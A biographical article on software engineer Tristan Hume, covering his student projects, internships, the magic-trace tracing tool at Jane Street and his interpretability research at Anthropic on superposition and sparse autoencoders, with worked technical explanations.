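# Tristan Hume: from Waterloo and Jane Street to interpretability and performance engineering at Anthropic

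## Studies, internships and open-source projects, to 2019

Tristan Hume is a software engineer who runs a performance optimization team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. He studied computer science at the University of Waterloo, in Canada, from 2014 to 2019. He then worked as a developer at Jane Street, a trading firm, from August 2019 to January 2022, and joined Anthropic in February 2022 as an interpretability researcher. These dates come from his résumé and yearly project list. Hume is the only source for much of the early record, though code or outside notices survive for several projects.

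Performance engineering means making programs run faster or on less hardware by measuring where the time goes and changing the code. At an AI company, much of that code runs on accelerators, chips for the arithmetic of machine learning, such as graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it.

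### School projects and Shopify

Hume began programming in 2005 by making websites. In grade 10 he wrote a compiler for Turing, a language for teaching beginners to program. The compiler used LLVM, an open-source toolkit, to generate machine code. He added an editor, and the package won the Ottawa AppJam contest in 2013.

After two short jobs in 2012, at Halogen Software and the Eclipse Foundation, Hume worked at the online-shop company Shopify in the summers of 2013, 2014 and 2015. In the first summer he wrote a new parser for Liquid, Shopify's template language, because the old one accepted almost any input without reporting an error. He explained the old parser's flaws in a talk to the whole company. Its chief executive, Tobi Lütke, had written the old parser but had already agreed with him about the problem, as Hume recalls in *Things I've Learned Doing Internships* (2017). In 2014 he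 worked on deployment tools, and in 2015 on the form merchants use to fulfil orders and buy shipping labels.

### Waterloo

Waterloo's co-op programme includes six four-month work terms. Hume spent his early 2016 term at the university's human-computer interaction lab, building a hands-free replacement for the mouse. Gaze alone is too imprecise for this. Hume writes in *Eye Tracking Mouse Control Ideas* (2017) that eye trackers could locate his gaze only to within a circle about 4 cm across, and many buttons are far smaller. Head tracking is precise but slower at moving the pointer long distances.

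His system, PolyMouse, combines head tracking and eye tracking. Small head movements steer the pointer. When the user looks at a distant part of the screen, the software quickly moves the pointer to that area, and the user moves it the rest of the way with their head. The user clicks by making a short "sss" sound and drags by making a long one.

Hume measured the system's speed with a standard pointing test based on Fitts' law, which gives more credit for hitting small or distant targets. He scored about 4.5 bits per second, and one other person reached 3.9 after about two hours of practice. Newcomers reached about 3.2 within minutes. In the system's documentation, Hume said it was faster for him than a trackpad, but on his résumé he described it as similar to one. He never ran a formal experiment, and the two highest scores came from practised users, one of them the inventor, so the results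 are weak evidence of how fast other people would be.

He was also vice president of the Computer Science Club in 2017 and its treasurer in 2019. He gave talks there on Unix tools and on how text editors highlight code, and helped organise TerribleHack, a student hackathon.

In his final term, Hume took the compilers course, whose project was to write a compiler from a large subset of Java to x86 assembly, the low-level instructions of Intel-style processors. He and two teammates wrote theirs in about 6,800 lines of Rust, a language for fast, memory-safe programs. The lectures recommended a parser generator, a program that turns a formal grammar into a parser, but Hume proposed writing the parser by hand, with a function for each construct of the language. He explains in *Writing a Compiler in Rust* (2019) that each function could then read a construct, check it and build its part of the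 program tree in one place. The team also printed assembly as plain text, without a data structure for the instructions.

Afterwards he compared the size of his team's code with that of six other projects for the same course. In *Comparing the Same Project in Rust, Haskell, C++, Python, Scala and OCaml* (2019), he reported that the Python compiler was about half the size of his team's, the Scala one 0.7 times and the C++ one 1.4 times. The Haskell and OCaml compilers were between 1.0 and 1.6 times the size, depending on how he counted. The largest gap was with another Rust team, which wrote about three times as much code and passed only four of the ten secret tests, while Hume's team passed all ten. He attributed the difference to the other team's design, which included instruction data structures that his team had skipped and lacked shared code for walking the program tree.

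He compared only a handful of projects, mostly by people he knew. But nearly all of the projects had the same tests and deadlines, and nobody knew he would later count the lines of code. The results are therefore fair evidence against a claim he had seen online, that a compiler written in Haskell inherently needs half as much code as one written in C++.

### Jane Street, Google and Cruise

Hume first worked at Jane Street as an intern in London from September to December 2016. He wrote a debugging tool that finds every path through a set of matching rules under given constraints. He also wrote code in OCaml, the firm's main language, that reads a market data feed without allocating memory as it runs, which avoids delays from memory management. His third project was the tree diff described below.

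From May to August 2017, Hume worked at Google on merging text edits across devices. From January to April 2018, he worked at Cruise, a self-driving car company, where he built an internal system for training machine-learning models and a model that detects flares from rain on camera lenses.

### A tree diff as path finding

Jane Street keeps settings for its trading systems in files of nested lists. Staff often want a change to apply on one day only, such as an election day. The format's `:date-switch` construct allows this by holding one version of some settings for a given date and another for all other dates. Typing these blocks by hand was slow and error-prone, so the firm asked Hume for a tool that would compare an edited file with the saved version and wrap the differences in `:date-switch` blocks.

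There are many correct ways to do that, including a single switch around the whole file. Hume first tried simple rules, which worked for single edits but sometimes duplicated a thousand-line list because of a small change elsewhere. He then defined the best answer as the file with the fewest characters and looked for an algorithm that would always find it. He describes the five-week project in *Designing a Tree Diff Algorithm Using Dynamic Programming and A\** (2017).

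The starting point is a simpler problem: turning one flat list into another with the fewest insertions and deletions. Take the old list `abcd` and the new list `bcad`. Draw a grid of points (i, j), where i counts the old letters already dealt with and j the new ones. Every partial alignment of the two lists ends at one of these points, and a full alignment is a path from (0, 0) to (4, 4). There are three moves:

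- Delete the next old letter: i rises by 1, at cost 1.
- Insert the next new letter: j rises by 1, at cost 1.
- Keep a letter, if the next old and new letters are the same: both rise by 1, at no cost.

The path with the lowest total, 2, deletes `a`, keeps `b` and `c`, inserts `a` and keeps `d`. The number of possible paths grows exponentially with the length of the lists. But the best way to finish from a given point does not depend on how the path got there, so a program can work it out once per point and store it, a technique called dynamic programming. There are 25 points here, and about a hundred million for two lists of ten thousand items.

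A* search, a standard path-finding method, avoids most of them. It ranks each point by the cost so far plus an estimate of the remaining cost, and continues from the point with the lowest sum. If the estimate is never too high, the first path it completes has the lowest possible cost. In this example, a safe estimate is the difference between i and j, since the remaining lists differ in length by that much and each extra letter needs an insertion or deletion. The point (0, 4), which inserts all four new letters before handling any old ones, has a cost of 4 and an estimate of 4. The search never explores it because the sum of 8 is above the true answer of 2. Only nine of the 25 points have a sum of 2 or less, and they lie along the diagonal.

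Hume's real problem needed two additions. For nested lists, he added a "recurse" move, available when the next item on both sides is a list. This move adds the size of the best diff between those two lists to the total. For switches, he used two grids, one for positions outside a switch and one for positions inside. The search can keep items only outside a switch and insert or delete them only inside one. It can leave a switch only as part of an insertion or deletion, because otherwise it could enter and leave forever at the same point.

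The costs also changed, from counts of edits to characters in the output. An item outside a switch adds its length once. Inside a switch, old and new items add their lengths to separate branches, and each switch adds a fixed overhead for its syntax. For example, suppose `(a b c)` becomes `(A b C)`, where the middle item is L characters long, the others are one character each, and the overhead is k characters. Ignoring spacing, one switch around all three items costs k + 2L + 4, since the middle item appears twice, while two small switches cost 2k + L + 4. The single switch is smaller whenever L is less than k. This matches how a person would write it, repeating a short item but never a very long one.

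The first version gave good results but was slow, and its running time grew roughly as the cube of the file size. Hume measured where the time went and found that the program kept recomputing the sizes of trees. He made difficult cases over 100 times faster by storing those sizes, skipping identical stretches at the start and end of lists, and delaying the construction of output. Files of more than 10,000 lines could still take up to five minutes, so he used the A* search algorithm. To estimate how much output remained, he took the size of the larger of the unread parts of the two lists, because the remaining output has to contain both parts and so cannot be smaller than either. His largest test case then finished instantly.

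He later wrote a small public version in Rust for flat sequences. It took 0.26 seconds to align a 10,000-letter gene sequence that needed 107 edits, which he noted was still far slower than specialist software. In *How to design a tree diffing algorithm*, Jane Street's Yaron Minsky introduced the article to the firm's readers as an intern's work. *Structural Diffs*, a page on the GitHub wiki for the code-comparison tool difftastic, lists the project among earlier approaches.

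### Merging offline edits in Xi

According to 9to5Google, Raph Levien of Google's Fuchsia operating system team was developing Xi, a text editor designed mainly for speed. Hume's task was to let a person edit the same document on several devices, even offline, and end up with the same text on all of them. Xi already used a conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT), a structure whose copies can change independently and still merge to one result, for undo and for plugins that edit text in the background. During his internship, Hume added merging between devices and overhauled the underlying structures. He says on his homepage that he wrote the long Xi document describing the result.

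Xi keeps every character that anyone has ever inserted, in order, and marks some as deleted. The document calls this sequence a union string. If the union string is `abcdefgh` and `b`, `f` and `h` are marked as deleted, the user sees `acdeg`. The deleted characters, or tombstones, keep their positions, so Xi can place an insertion correctly even if the characters around it have been deleted. Xi stores the visible text and the tombstones separately for speed.

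Each edit becomes a revision that records which positions in the union string it inserted or deleted. Only insertions can shift those positions. To reuse an old revision, the program shifts its positions by the length of any text that later revisions inserted before them.

A merge brings in another device's changes as follows:

1. Find the revisions that both devices share, by their IDs.
2. On each side, recalculate the new revisions as if they came after all the shared ones.
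3. Shift the other device's new revisions past this device's new insertions.
4. Apply them to the text and add them to the end of the history.

Conflicts arise in the third step, when both devices have inserted text at the same spot. Suppose two devices hold `AB`, and while offline one inserts `X` between the letters and the other inserts `Y`. Both insertions are at position 1, counting from zero. Xi puts the edit with the lower priority number first, and breaks ties with a random ID that each device picks for its editing session. If the priorities tie and the first device has the lower ID, each device puts `X` before `Y` when it merges the other's edit, and both show `AXYB`. If the second device had also deleted `A`, `A` would remain as a tombstone, `X` would still go after it, and both devices would show `XYB`.

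Other collaborative editors, including Google Docs, keep users' copies consistent by sending all edits through a central server. Xi's method needs no central server, but it has to store deleted text and a long history. When Hume documented the method, merging did not yet support undo, and the program would crash if the history contained one. The developer Simon Willison linked to the document in October 2017, in *The Xi Text Engine CRDT*, and praised the "very interesting computer science" behind the editor.

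### syntect

Xi used syntect, Hume's Rust library for syntax highlighting, to colour keywords, strings and comments in source code. The library reads grammar files written for Sublime Text, a commercial editor, so it supports many languages without new grammars. These grammars use many regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text, to label each piece of text. syntect packs the labels into a compact binary form and compares them with a few processor instructions. It also stores earlier pattern matches and prepares each pattern only when it is first needed.

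In Hume's benchmark, the library highlighted 9,200 lines of JavaScript in 600 milliseconds on a 2012 laptop. Sublime Text took 98 milliseconds, and Visual Studio Code took around two seconds, which he timed with a stopwatch. The comparison is old and partly rough, and Hume calls the library one of the faster highlighters but not the fastest. An editor can also save the highlighter's state every thousand lines or so and, after a change, restart from the nearest saved point instead of the top of the file.

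The terminal tools bat and delta, which display files and code changes, use syntect, as do the website generator Zola and the typesetting system Typst. As of July 2026, Hume described the library as mostly complete and said that he still maintained it and reviewed other people's changes. As of August 2026, the latest version was 5.3.0, released no later than late September 2025 according to Red Hat Bugzilla's *rust-syntect-5.3.0 is available* (2025). Hume now shares the work. Docs.rs' *syntect 5.3.0* lists four owners, and he credits three other contributors with the most important improvements since version 1.0.

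### What makes a good job

Hume published his article on internships in April 2017, after seven of them. He argues mainly that he had overrated interesting projects. At Shopify in 2015 he redesigned a web form, a task that sounds dull, and enjoyed it more than the eye-tracking research he chose for himself a term later. He explains that even an exciting project consists largely of debugging, restructuring and connecting parts, much as a web form does, and that he worked alone in the lab, whereas at Shopify he had a close team and an excellent manager. He still considered an interesting project a significant advantage, but one to use when choosing between two good jobs.

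He also valued good tools, which at the Eclipse Foundation had let him fix 11-year-old bugs in an unfamiliar code base of several million lines. At Jane Street he admired employees' freedom to do what they thought best for the company with few formal approvals, though he doubted that this would work at most firms. He praised the company's interviews, which had two interviewers and used questions that staff had tested in advance.

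Hume had resolved not to intern at the same company twice while at Waterloo, so that he could see as many workplaces as possible. He wrote that he would probably return to his favourite past employer after graduating, and in August 2019 he went back to Jane Street.

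## Jane Street and magic-trace, 2019 to January 2022

Hume moved to New York in 2019 and returned to Jane Street that year as a full-time developer. His main public work from these years is magic-trace, a tracing tool he built in 2021 with an intern, Chris Lambert. Tracing means recording timestamped events from a running program, usually to view them on a timeline. Magic-trace shows every function call a program made during the last few milliseconds.

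### Telefork

A coworker was thinking about how programmers should run jobs on a cluster of computers, and Hume joked that they should just call `telefork()` and have their program resume on every machine. The name plays on `fork`, the Unix operation that splits a running program into two copies on the same computer. Hume then wrote a version that copies a running program to one other computer and described it in *Teleforking a process onto a different computer!* (2020).

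A running Linux program consists mainly of its memory, which holds its code and data, and the processor's registers, which hold its current position and the values it is working on. Telefork freezes a copy of the program and sends the copy's memory and register values over the network. The receiving computer creates a second frozen program, clears its memory, loads the incoming memory at the same addresses, restores the registers and lets the program continue.

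To reload the memory, the frozen program itself has to send Linux requests to rearrange it, but by then the program's own code is gone. Telefork therefore finds an instruction for sending such requests in a small block of system code that Linux places in every program. It makes the frozen program run this instruction repeatedly, setting the registers each time to specify a different request.

The library is about 500 lines of Rust. In Hume's demonstration, a 64-core cloud machine rendered an image in 8 seconds, and copying the program took 6 seconds each way. The total of 20 seconds was half the time his laptop needed. Telefork cannot copy open files or network connections, and it copies only one thread of execution, so Hume presented it as a fun demonstration and advised against serious use. Older systems such as CRIU and DMTCP copy more of a program's state but are far more complex. Hackaday's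 *Beam Your Program to Another Computer* (2020) covered the project ten days later.

Hume wrote that one of his favourite techniques is to look for a lesser-known layer of a system where a seemingly near-impossible task takes little work. He gave another example, Numderline, a 2019 program that alters fonts to underline alternate groups of three digits, which makes long numbers easier to read. In 2020 he built a device that uses a light sensor to measure the delay between a key press and the change on the screen.

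### What sampling misses

Andrew Hunter, a performance engineer at Jane Street, said that the firm's trading systems spend 95 to 99 per cent of their time waiting for network packets in *Performance Engineering on Hard Mode* (2023), an episode of its podcast, Signals and Threads. Performance matters during the short burst of work after a packet arrives, when the system decides whether to trade.

Programmers usually look for slow code with a sampling profiler, which interrupts a program at intervals and counts which functions were running. In *Magic-trace*, a post on Jane Street's blog dated 11 January 2022, Hume gives a typical interval of 250 microseconds. If a program handles a packet in 1 microsecond, the profiler samples the handler in about one run out of 250. After 1,000 packets it has about four samples, each from a different run. More samples would give a good average, but they would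 not show the order of events within one run or why a particular response was slow.

Hunter described a delay that even a profiler limited to the important moments would have missed. A system quickly decided to send an order and quickly sent it, but 200 microseconds passed between the two steps because the program had put the message on a low-priority queue. The profiler would have found nothing because neither step was slow.

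### Instrumentation and hardware tracing

One alternative is instrumentation, in which programmers add code that records when chosen functions start and end. At Jane Street, Hume wrote a library that does this for OCaml. In his December 2023 survey, *All my favorite tracing tools*, he says the library adds under 10 nanoseconds per span (a timed stretch of work, such as a function call). He estimates that it would have been closer to 4 nanoseconds without limitations in OCaml.

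The library is fast partly because it writes each event straight into a buffer in its final form, the Fuchsia Trace Format. This compact binary format stores an event's name once and then refers back to it. It also accepts raw readings from the processor's clock, which the viewer can convert to ordinary time later. According to the documentation for *package tracing*, the low-level writer allocates no memory as it runs. Jane Street had released the library as open source by January 2022.

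Overhead varies widely among other libraries. Hume puts Tracy, a profiler popular with game developers, at about 2 nanoseconds per span and Perfetto's C++ library at about 600. Perfetto is Google's open-source tracing system, whose viewer displays traces on a zoomable timeline. *Profiling in production with function call traces* (2025), by the developer of the C++ tracer funtrace, reports that funtrace takes 8 to 9 nanoseconds per entry, with two entries per call.

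Even this small overhead matters if programmers instrument every function. Adding 2 nanoseconds to a function that takes 1 nanosecond triples its running time. So programmers usually choose which functions to record, and the trace doesn't help if the problem is in one they left out.

Intel Processor Trace avoids this choice. This processor feature records a program's control flow, the path it takes through its code, with fine-grained timing. It saves only enough data to reconstruct that path. Suppose a function calls `buy` if a price is low enough and `wait` otherwise. The processor records one bit for the outcome of the test but nothing for the call itself, because the code already gives the destination. It has to record an address only when the destination depends on data, as with a call through a pointer.

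Software called a decoder later walks through the same machine code. At each test, it reads the next bit and follows the matching path. The Linux manual page *perf-intel-pt(1)* explains that the decoder therefore needs the exact code that ran, which makes the method hard to use with programs that generate code as they run.

| Method | What it records | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling profiler | The functions running at each interruption | A brief interruption per sample |
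| Instrumentation | Chosen functions, and data such as their arguments | About 2 to 600 nanoseconds per span |
| Intel Processor Trace | The full path through the code | A 2 to 20 per cent slowdown and about 1 GB of data per second |

### How magic-trace works

Hume thought that almost nobody used Intel Processor Trace, because capturing the data was difficult and the result was an enormous text file. magic-trace makes it usable by keeping only a short stretch of the recording and drawing it as a timeline:

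1. The processor writes about 1 GB of trace data a second into a circular buffer, an area of memory in which new data overwrites the oldest.
2. The user chooses a function as the trigger. magic-trace sets a hardware breakpoint on it: it gives the processor the function's address, and the processor raises an alert when the program gets there.
3. magic-trace saves the contents of the buffer. The last 10 milliseconds take up about 10 MB.
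4. The decoder replays the program's instructions and lists the calls and returns. magic-trace adds a function to the stack at each call and removes it at each return, which shows what called what.
5. A modified version of Perfetto's viewer shows each call as a bar, with the calls it made nested under it. Jane Street changed the viewer so that users could zoom in to single nanoseconds.

Programmers do not need to predict when a problem will occur. They can add an empty function that the program calls only after an unusually slow response, and use it as the trigger. By then the buffer already holds the events that led up to the call. According to the project's README, as recorded by the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, calling the function adds about 10 microseconds, and only when magic-trace takes a snapshot.

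Hume wrote that Intel Processor Trace slows programs by 2 to 20 per cent. All the Jane Street programs he tested slowed by less than 10 per cent, and most by less than 5. The README lists a slowdown of 2 to 10 per cent for magic-trace.

### Building the tool

In the summer of 2021, Hume and some colleagues were discussing how hard it was to profile very short stretches of work. Hume had just written a library for visualising traces and read the documentation for Processor Trace, and he saw how to combine the two. He drafted a new project for the second half of Lambert's internship. Lambert built the first version in under a week on top of perf, the standard Linux profiler. He wrote the code to request snapshots and to turn perf's text output into call stacks.

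That output was slow to read and lacked details they needed to follow OCaml's exceptions, which can jump out of several functions at once. So the two tried to use the Linux kernel's tracing interface and Intel's decoding library directly. They found no sign that anyone had combined them before. Hume searched the documentation and source code for answers, while Lambert wrote and debugged the C code. They had a basic version working by the end of the internship, and Hume finished it. Lambert concluded that they should have modified perf instead. Jane Street eventually abandoned the direct approach, and by spring 2025 magic-trace used perf again.

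After Lambert left, Hume wanted the tool to attach to programs that were already running. In the original design, a program triggered a snapshot by signalling its parent process, so magic-trace had to start the program itself. Hume could have added a small message server to every program, but he disliked making everyone's programs larger for a tool they might never use. He spent a day looking for alternatives and found that the kernel could report hardware breakpoints, which need no change to the program and add no overhead when magic-trace is not attached.

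Hume saw this as typical of his taste in programming. He wrote that he enjoys asking himself, "could I obliterate this problem by being willing to do cursed things?" He acknowledged that standard solutions need less research, cause fewer problems and are easier for colleagues to maintain. But he argued that most people avoid obscure features, which leaves good opportunities for those who enjoy working with them.

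Hume also crashed the Linux kernel with an unusual combination of Processor Trace settings. He used the kernel's crash record and recent code changes to find the cause. A patch had added a flag that made one piece of data invalid to read, but its author had failed to add a check for the flag in one place.

Hume spent two weeks on another fault, in which the processor stopped recording before it reached the snapshot, but only on one program. He found no cause in the software, and the problem disappeared on a newer generation of Intel processors. He suspected SKL171, a fault on Intel's published list in which the processor may drop all trace data after an internal buffer overflows. He never confirmed this, and noted that a timing bug in the kernel could also explain the problem.

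### Problems it solved

Jane Street's staff had been using the tool for about a month when Hume described it. One trading system had become 100 nanoseconds slower after a code change. The trace showed that the compiler had stopped inlining a function (copying its code into the place that uses it), so the program now had to make a separate call. A similar decision explained why a new compiler version had slowed another trading system.

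The tool also helped with a problem its makers had not designed it for. Many Jane Street programs use Async, a library that lets one program handle many tasks. Each task runs until it gives way to the next, so one slow task delays all the others. Programmers could now trigger a snapshot after a task ran unusually long. In one case, the trace showed a loop spending seconds on a far larger collection than expected. A sampling profiler would have shown that the function used a lot of time, but not whether the program had called it too often or one call had been slow.

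Magic-trace keeps only the last 10 milliseconds of a 15-second turn. Hume explained that the method still works because those milliseconds usually contain the same repetitive work as the rest of the turn. It would miss a delay that ended earlier in the turn.

These cases rest on Hume's account, but colleagues who were still using the tool gave some support for it on the 2023 podcast. Hunter said he used the tool to find delays like the 200-microsecond one. The host, Ron Minsky, said he had seen people learn more from a trace taken at a random moment than from perf's output.

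### Limits

magic-trace's full tracing works only on Linux and on Intel processors from the Skylake generation, introduced in 2015, or later. Most virtual machines do not support it, which rules out much of the cloud. In April 2022 the tool's developers did not know whether it worked on virtual machines in any public cloud, according to magic-trace's *Supported platforms, programming languages, and runtimes*. They had heard of successes on an Amazon service that rents out whole physical machines.

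Decoding is slow too. Hume wrote that the fastest general-purpose decoder ran 60 times slower than the program it was tracing. At that speed, a typical 10-millisecond snapshot takes 0.6 seconds to decode, and a full second of trace takes a minute. The Linux manual page gives a slowdown of 100 to 1,000 times, which would mean 1 to 10 seconds for the same snapshot. These delays are acceptable only for short recordings.

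The timeline can also mislead, because modern processors work on many instructions at once, often out of order, and two functions shown one after the other may have partly overlapped. Intel Processor Trace records instructions in program order, as the processor completes them, so the trace shows exactly which functions ran, how often and in what sequence, unless the processor drops data or the decoder loses sync with the trace data.

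The timing is less exact because the processor sends cycle counts, the most precise time data, only alongside other trace data, not after every instruction. Hume put the accuracy at around 30 nanoseconds, so the calls lasting 1 to 3 nanoseconds in his example timeline did happen, but their displayed durations are only estimates. The 100-nanosecond regression was well above this limit, and it came from an extra function call, which the trace records reliably.

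### Development after Hume left

Jane Street released magic-trace as open source and still maintains it, and the README credits Hume as the original author. In 2022 another intern, Aaron Lamoreaux, added a sampling mode that works on AMD processors and can cover 20 seconds or even 20 minutes but doesn't record every call, according to Jane Street's *What the interns have wrought 2022* (2022). Lamoreaux also wrote a filter that discards jumps within a function before magic-trace reads them, which cut the time perf took to produce its output for a 180 MB recording from 110 seconds to 54. Other developers added kernel tracing and better handling of OCaml exceptions, according to Jane Street's *Releases*.

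In 2025, the engineer behind funtrace called magic-trace "awesome" and was astonished that companies with their own servers did not all buy Intel hardware and run magic-trace constantly. He noted that AMD still had no equivalent feature. He also said that tracing tools in general are harder to start using than sampling profilers, which work immediately, because someone has to decide which moments to capture and usually has to change the program to do so.

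In March 2026, the latest release of magic-trace was version 1.2.4, from about April 2025, and the project had nearly 5,000 GitHub stars, according to Ecosyste.ms' *github.com/janestreet/magic-trace*. A copy of the code on GitCode includes later changes, up to May 2026, among them a December 2025 move to OxCaml, Jane Street's extended version of OCaml.

Before a fix in about April 2026, magic-trace could wait forever if the trigger function ran very often. The hardware breakpoint, a feature Hume introduced, fired only once, and sometimes did so before magic-trace had started listening for it. The tool now starts listening before it switches the breakpoint on. Kevin Svetlitski of Jane Street wrote that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had produced the entire first version of the fix, which he then cleaned up by hand.

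## Interpretability research at Anthropic, 2022 to 2023

Hume started at Anthropic on 7 February 2022, ten days after leaving Jane Street. He moved to San Francisco and joined Chris Olah's team, which did mechanistic interpretability research on large language models. He gives no reason for the move in his résumé or project list.

The team wanted to split a network into parts that people could understand one at a time. Single neurons often don't work as those parts, because many respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

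A likely cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with each other. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations (the numbers its neurons produce). Most of Hume's credited research at Anthropic is about superposition.

### A toy model

In September 2022, Elhage, Hume and colleagues published *Toy Models of Superposition*, which showed superposition in networks small enough to analyse completely. They used synthetic input data, so they knew the features in advance, which nobody does for a real language model.

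Each input is a list of n numbers, x, with one number per feature. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter list of m numbers, h, and then tries to rebuild the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each feature has a column in the matrix W that gives its direction in the compressed space. The network reads a feature back by multiplying h by that column, adding an adjustment called the bias, b, and applying ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared errors, weighted by the importance the researchers gave each feature.

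Without ReLU, the best solution is to store the m most important features at right angles and ignore the rest. ReLU lets the network tolerate some overlap between features because it removes negative interference, and a negative bias cancels small amounts of positive interference.

### Five features in two dimensions

When the team trained a network to store five equally important features, each active in 5 per cent of inputs, in two dimensions, the columns formed a regular pentagon. If the features are labelled A to E in order around the pentagon, neighbours are 72 degrees apart.

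A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose A alone is active, with a value of 1. The network should read 1 for A and 0 for its neighbours, B and E. If s is the squared length of each column, this requires:

- s + b = 1
- s cos 72° + b = 0

The solution is s = 1.447 and b = −0.447. The other two features, C and D, are 144 degrees from A. Their readings come to −1.618 before ReLU, which turns them into zero, so the network recovers the input exactly. Trouble starts when two features are active:

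| Active features | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1.447 | 1.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network overstates A and B when both are active, but when A and C are active, it misses both and reports B, which is absent. A's reading gets 1.447 from A itself, −1.171 from C and −0.447 from the bias, which adds up to slightly less than zero, and the same happens to C. B lies between them, so its reading gets 0.447 from each and −0.447 from the bias, for a total of 0.447.

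These errors matter little if features are sparse. When each of the five features is active 5 per cent of the time, two or more are active in only 2.3 per cent of inputs, compared with 81 per cent if each were active half the time. A network without superposition would avoid the interference but could store only two of the features, and would miss the other three whenever they occurred.

The recovery is exact only for a value of 1. If A has a value of 0.5, these settings give a reading of 0.28. A trained network has to handle the whole range from 0 to 1, so its settings are a compromise.

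### The phase change

The simplest case has two features and one dimension. The network can keep the first feature, keep the second, or store both in opposite directions, with W = [1, −1]. Storing both lets it recover either feature perfectly when the other is absent, but the two features partly cancel when both are active.

The losses are easy to compare if we leave out the bias. Let p be the probability that a feature is active, and suppose the first feature has importance 1 and the second has a lower importance, I.

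- Ignoring the second feature costs Ip/3 on average, because the average square of a random number between 0 and 1 is 1/3.
- Storing both costs (1 + I)p²/6. Errors occur only when both features are active, which has a probability of p². Each reading is then too low by the smaller of the two values, whose average square is 1/6.

Storing both is therefore better when p is below 2I/(1 + I). If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, the threshold is about 18 per cent. As p falls past the threshold, the best of these solutions switches abruptly from leaving out the second feature completely to storing both at full strength. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change.

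They also trained ten networks at each of many combinations of importance and sparsity, and found similar boundaries. Tom McGrath of DeepMind then solved the two-feature case exactly, without the bias, and found that one transition was smooth and another appeared abrupt. He also found a solution the team had missed, in which both features point the same way. It occurs when both are important and often active.

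In larger networks, with 400 features and 30 dimensions, features formed opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. The team suspected that this geometry was partly specific to the toy model. Researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Redwood Research independently reproduced the basic results, so there is strong evidence that superposition occurs in such networks. The experiments can't show how much large language models use superposition.

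### Why list every feature?

The team was interested in superposition partly because testing can reveal harmful behaviour only in situations that testers think of. Elhage and colleagues argued that a complete list of a model's features would let researchers make claims about everything it computes, including problems nobody had anticipated.

They hoped to show that features for deception play no part in certain computations. They did not expect to prove a model safe by finding no such features, since a model that understands the world needs to represent deception.

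Superposition makes a model's features hard to identify. If every feature had its own neuron, researchers could find the features by listing the neurons. With superposition, they don't know which directions represent features or how many there are. They also can't find one direction, remove it from the activations and search what remains, because that damages the other features. In the pentagon, removing A's direction leaves the other four features sharing a single dimension.

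The paper sets out three ways to deal with this: train models that have no superposition, find the feature directions in an ordinary model after training, or combine the two.

Hume is the second of the paper's 16 authors. On his homepage, co-author Henighan marks Hume with the star the paper uses for core research contributors. The contribution statement credits others with the experiments. It lists Hume among the 13 people especially involved in developing the theory and the five central to the strategic argument. It adds that he "brainstormed extensively about ways one might solve superposition" and pushed Olah on the topic. He also drafted some sections and helped with the illustrations.

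Hume is one of four authors starred in Henighan's list for a follow-up, *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023). The paper extends the toy model to limited training data and examines when networks memorise individual examples. Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student, replicated most of its findings. On Manifund, a funding site, a user named trishume wrote that Hobbhahn's outside research had helped inform the Anthropic team's strategy.

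dblp, an index of computer science papers, lists Hume among the many authors of two other Anthropic papers from 2022. One is about training an assistant with human feedback, and the other about the effects of repeated training data.

### Why the team turned to sparse autoencoders

The team first hoped to train models without superposition, even if they performed worse, because such models would be useful for research. Hume's colleague Brian Chen trained networks in which usually only one neuron was active at a time. This should have prevented superposition, but each neuron still responded to several features.

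Bricken and colleagues explain why with an example in which each input contains one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature has a different correct next word. The model has one neuron, which either fires or doesn't.

If the neuron fires only for A, the model gives the correct word a probability of 1 a quarter of the time and 1/3 otherwise. Its average loss, the penalty that training reduces, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for A or B, the model always gives the correct word a probability of 1/2, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings.

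This left the option of finding the directions after training, a problem known as dictionary learning. Hume led an early version of that project before handing it over to Henighan. The team tried several standard methods, then chose the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. It has three parts, where x now stands for the language model's activations:

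- **Encoder:** f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ). This calculates how active each feature is.
- **Decoder:** x̂ = b_d + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … This multiplies each feature's activity by its direction, d, which has a length of 1, and adds the results to rebuild the activations.
- **Loss:** ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …). The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises feature activity. Researchers choose λ to set the balance between them.

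The encoder works much like the second half of the toy model, but it has to learn the feature directions from the activations alone.

The pentagon shows why the second penalty helps. An activation of length 1 in A's direction can be written exactly as one unit of A, or as 1.618 units of B plus 1.618 units of E. The first description has a total activity of 1 and the second 3.24, so the penalty favours the simpler description.

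The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate activity. If the correct activity is 2 and λ is 1, the loss is (2 − f)² + f, which is lowest when f is 1.5.

### Hume's comment on LessWrong

In December 2022, researchers at the company Conjecture published a test of the method, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They created 512 random directions in 256 dimensions and mixed about five at a time. With a suitable penalty, the autoencoder recovered nearly all of the directions. Results on a small language model were unclear, and one of the researchers later suspected they had not trained the autoencoders for long enough.

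Hume praised Conjecture's work in a comment on the online forum LessWrong and wrote that Anthropic had recently been doing very similar things. His team was working mainly to make the technique and its loss more robust and to extend it to real data. The team's artificial data was simpler than Conjecture's, with features that were equally common and unrelated to each other. The team had also tried small image networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, because it could display their feature directions as pictures.

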